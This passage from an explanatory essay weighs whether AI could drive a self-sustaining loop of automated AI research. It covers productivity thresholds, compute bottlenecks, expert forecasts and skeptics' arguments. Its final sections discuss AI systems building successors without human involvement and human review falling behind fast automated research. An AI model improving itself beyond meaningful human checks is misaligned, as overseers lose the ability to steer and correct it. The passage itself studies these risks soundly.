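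They then used Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate m. Past data suggest that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score, so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass this test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

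The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 and spread it over the 16 points:

$$4^{1/16}\approx 1.09$$

A fourfold uplift works out to 9% per point, but they think fourfold is very likely too high. A twofold uplift would give only about 4%. An average of 15% per point would have required a nearly tenfold uplift over the whole period. Some of Anthropic's staff now report more than that in informal Slack polls, but they are rating a newer model.

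The 9% is an average over about a year and a half, which can hide a recent change. If AI had given no help over the first ten points and the entire fourfold uplift had come over the last six, each of those six would have been worth 26%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. They assumed that algorithms get three times as efficient each year, based on an estimate for pre-training only. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has more recently estimated ten times a year for the whole training process. With that figure, a/b is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

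Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which seems fair. The estimate is mainly useful for showing what companies would need to publish, most importantly how much they spend on running AI for their own research.

METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. To be self-sustaining, it would have to continue without more people, chips or other outside inputs, and Anthropic has been adding all of these.

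A loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then stall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks all the apples on the low branches and leaves the rest. Some kinds of improvement also have a maximum gain. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only make it twice as fast.

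### Would computing power hold it back?

However quickly an AI researcher can think of experiments, it still needs chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on work other than the final training runs of its products, mostly experiments. If chips are already scarce, a large number of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

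How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing computing power by thinking harder. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour replaced computing power easily (σ, the measure used earlier for code, was about 2.6). In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace computing power at all. Whitfill and Wu also helped write the September paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

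The disagreement is about how big an experiment has to be. If researchers can trust a result only when the test model is at least, say, a hundredth the size of the frontier model, then each experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow, and a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them. But if the stock of chips is fixed, frontier models can't grow much either. Better algorithms would then reduce the compute needed for an experiment of the same quality, so researchers could run more useful experiments.

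Training could be a bottleneck as well. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain from better algorithms appeared only in large models. In an extreme version of this, a model's capabilities depend on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes C ten times as large, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could then produce better algorithms but have no computer big enough to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same data, which is that people may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have such computers. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might instead look for algorithms that suit the chips they have.

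Better models also bring in revenue, which companies can spend on more chips. This creates a second feedback loop that doesn't depend on software. It is slower because factories and power stations take time to build, and people living nearby may object. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

### Two camps

Clark thinks it more than 60% likely that by the end of 2028 an AI system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He doesn't expect it in 2026. He thinks a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, though probably not at the frontier, where training is expensive and depends on a lot of very hard human work. He doubts that AI can yet come up with radically new ideas, but thinks it could still improve itself without them, more slowly.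 OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is close to Clark's date, but a company's target is weak evidence of when something will happen, and Clark co-founded one of OpenAI's rivals.

In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert estimate was a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put the chance at 8%. These estimates don't necessarily contradict Clark, since AI could do all the research without tripling that growth. They also predate most of the evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

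At the workshop that Toner and colleagues organised in July 2025, participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected AI to automate research quickly and become far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things.

The two camps often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. In the most dramatic scenario, AI takes over more and more of the work, and researchers become 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. But the same process could stall if each improvement yields too little to drive the next. Others thought that a few tasks would resist automation and hold back everything else. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie," progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

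New evidence may not settle this, because each camp can explain it in its own terms. When models were clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, skeptics of an explosion saw a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected one saw bad software that somebody would soon fix. Rapid automation of coding looks to the believers like the start of an explosion, while the skeptics note that code is unusually easy to specify and check. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 can be read either way, since METR measured it on well-specified tasks.

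The expanding pie may be the easiest of these pictures to test. If it is right, staff should keep getting new work as agents take over their old work. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where people now spend time reviewing and directing agents. But agents are taking over some of the reviewing too.

### Skills that need practice

An AI system that could do all of AI research might still fall well short of smarter-than-human AI. Some workshop participants found it obvious that such a system would be good at nearly everything else. Others thought AI companies had an unusual advantage in their own field, where they can record how experts work and run thousands of experiments. To become good at negotiating, running a factory or developing drugs, a system might need a lot of data from people who do those things, and companies would have to collect it.

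AI might also need practice. Toner and colleagues note that in many fields even the best experts have to try something, see what happens and use the result to plan the next attempt. An agent can find out within seconds whether its code works, but a drug company may wait years to learn whether a treatment does. Greater intelligence could improve the choice of drugs to test without shortening the time it takes to see whether patients recover or relapse.

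Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, made a related argument against runaway self-improvement in a 2018 report for the European Parliament. He argued that intelligence grows only in response to the right challenges, so a system that can rewrite itself won't necessarily become smarter. He also expected testing to take much longer as systems became more capable, because they would have more abilities to test.

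AlphaGo Zero is a partial answer to Bentley, since it created its own challenges by playing against itself. But this worked only because the rules of Go determine who has won. Simulators and automated laboratories could provide similar feedback in other fields, and robots already learn some skills in simulation. A system that learns a new task from very few examples would also need less practice. Nobody knows how much experience either approach would replace in fields such as medicine or politics.

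### Keeping people in the loop

Weston and Foerster, who wrote their paper at Meta, think full automation is the wrong goal. They want developers to train and test AI to be good at doing research with people, as developers already do for coding. They argue that this approach, which they call co-improvement, would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer because people could steer the research at every step.

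Weston and Foerster's case for speed is probably temporary, because it depends on people contributing something that AI can't, and they expect AI to overtake people at more and more tasks. At some point, waiting for a person's opinion would only slow the work down. They also present no experiment comparing the two approaches.

The safety case for keeping people involved holds even if AI is better at research. Someone who couldn't have designed an experiment may still notice that it is measuring the wrong thing, or object to its purpose. For models that edit themselves, Fan and colleagues similarly want a person to confirm each new version before anyone uses it.

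A person's approval is worth much less if they don't have time to understand what they are approving. Toner and colleagues expect people to have less time for this, because automated research would move faster and produce less that people can read, and competition would discourage companies from waiting. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change to its code.
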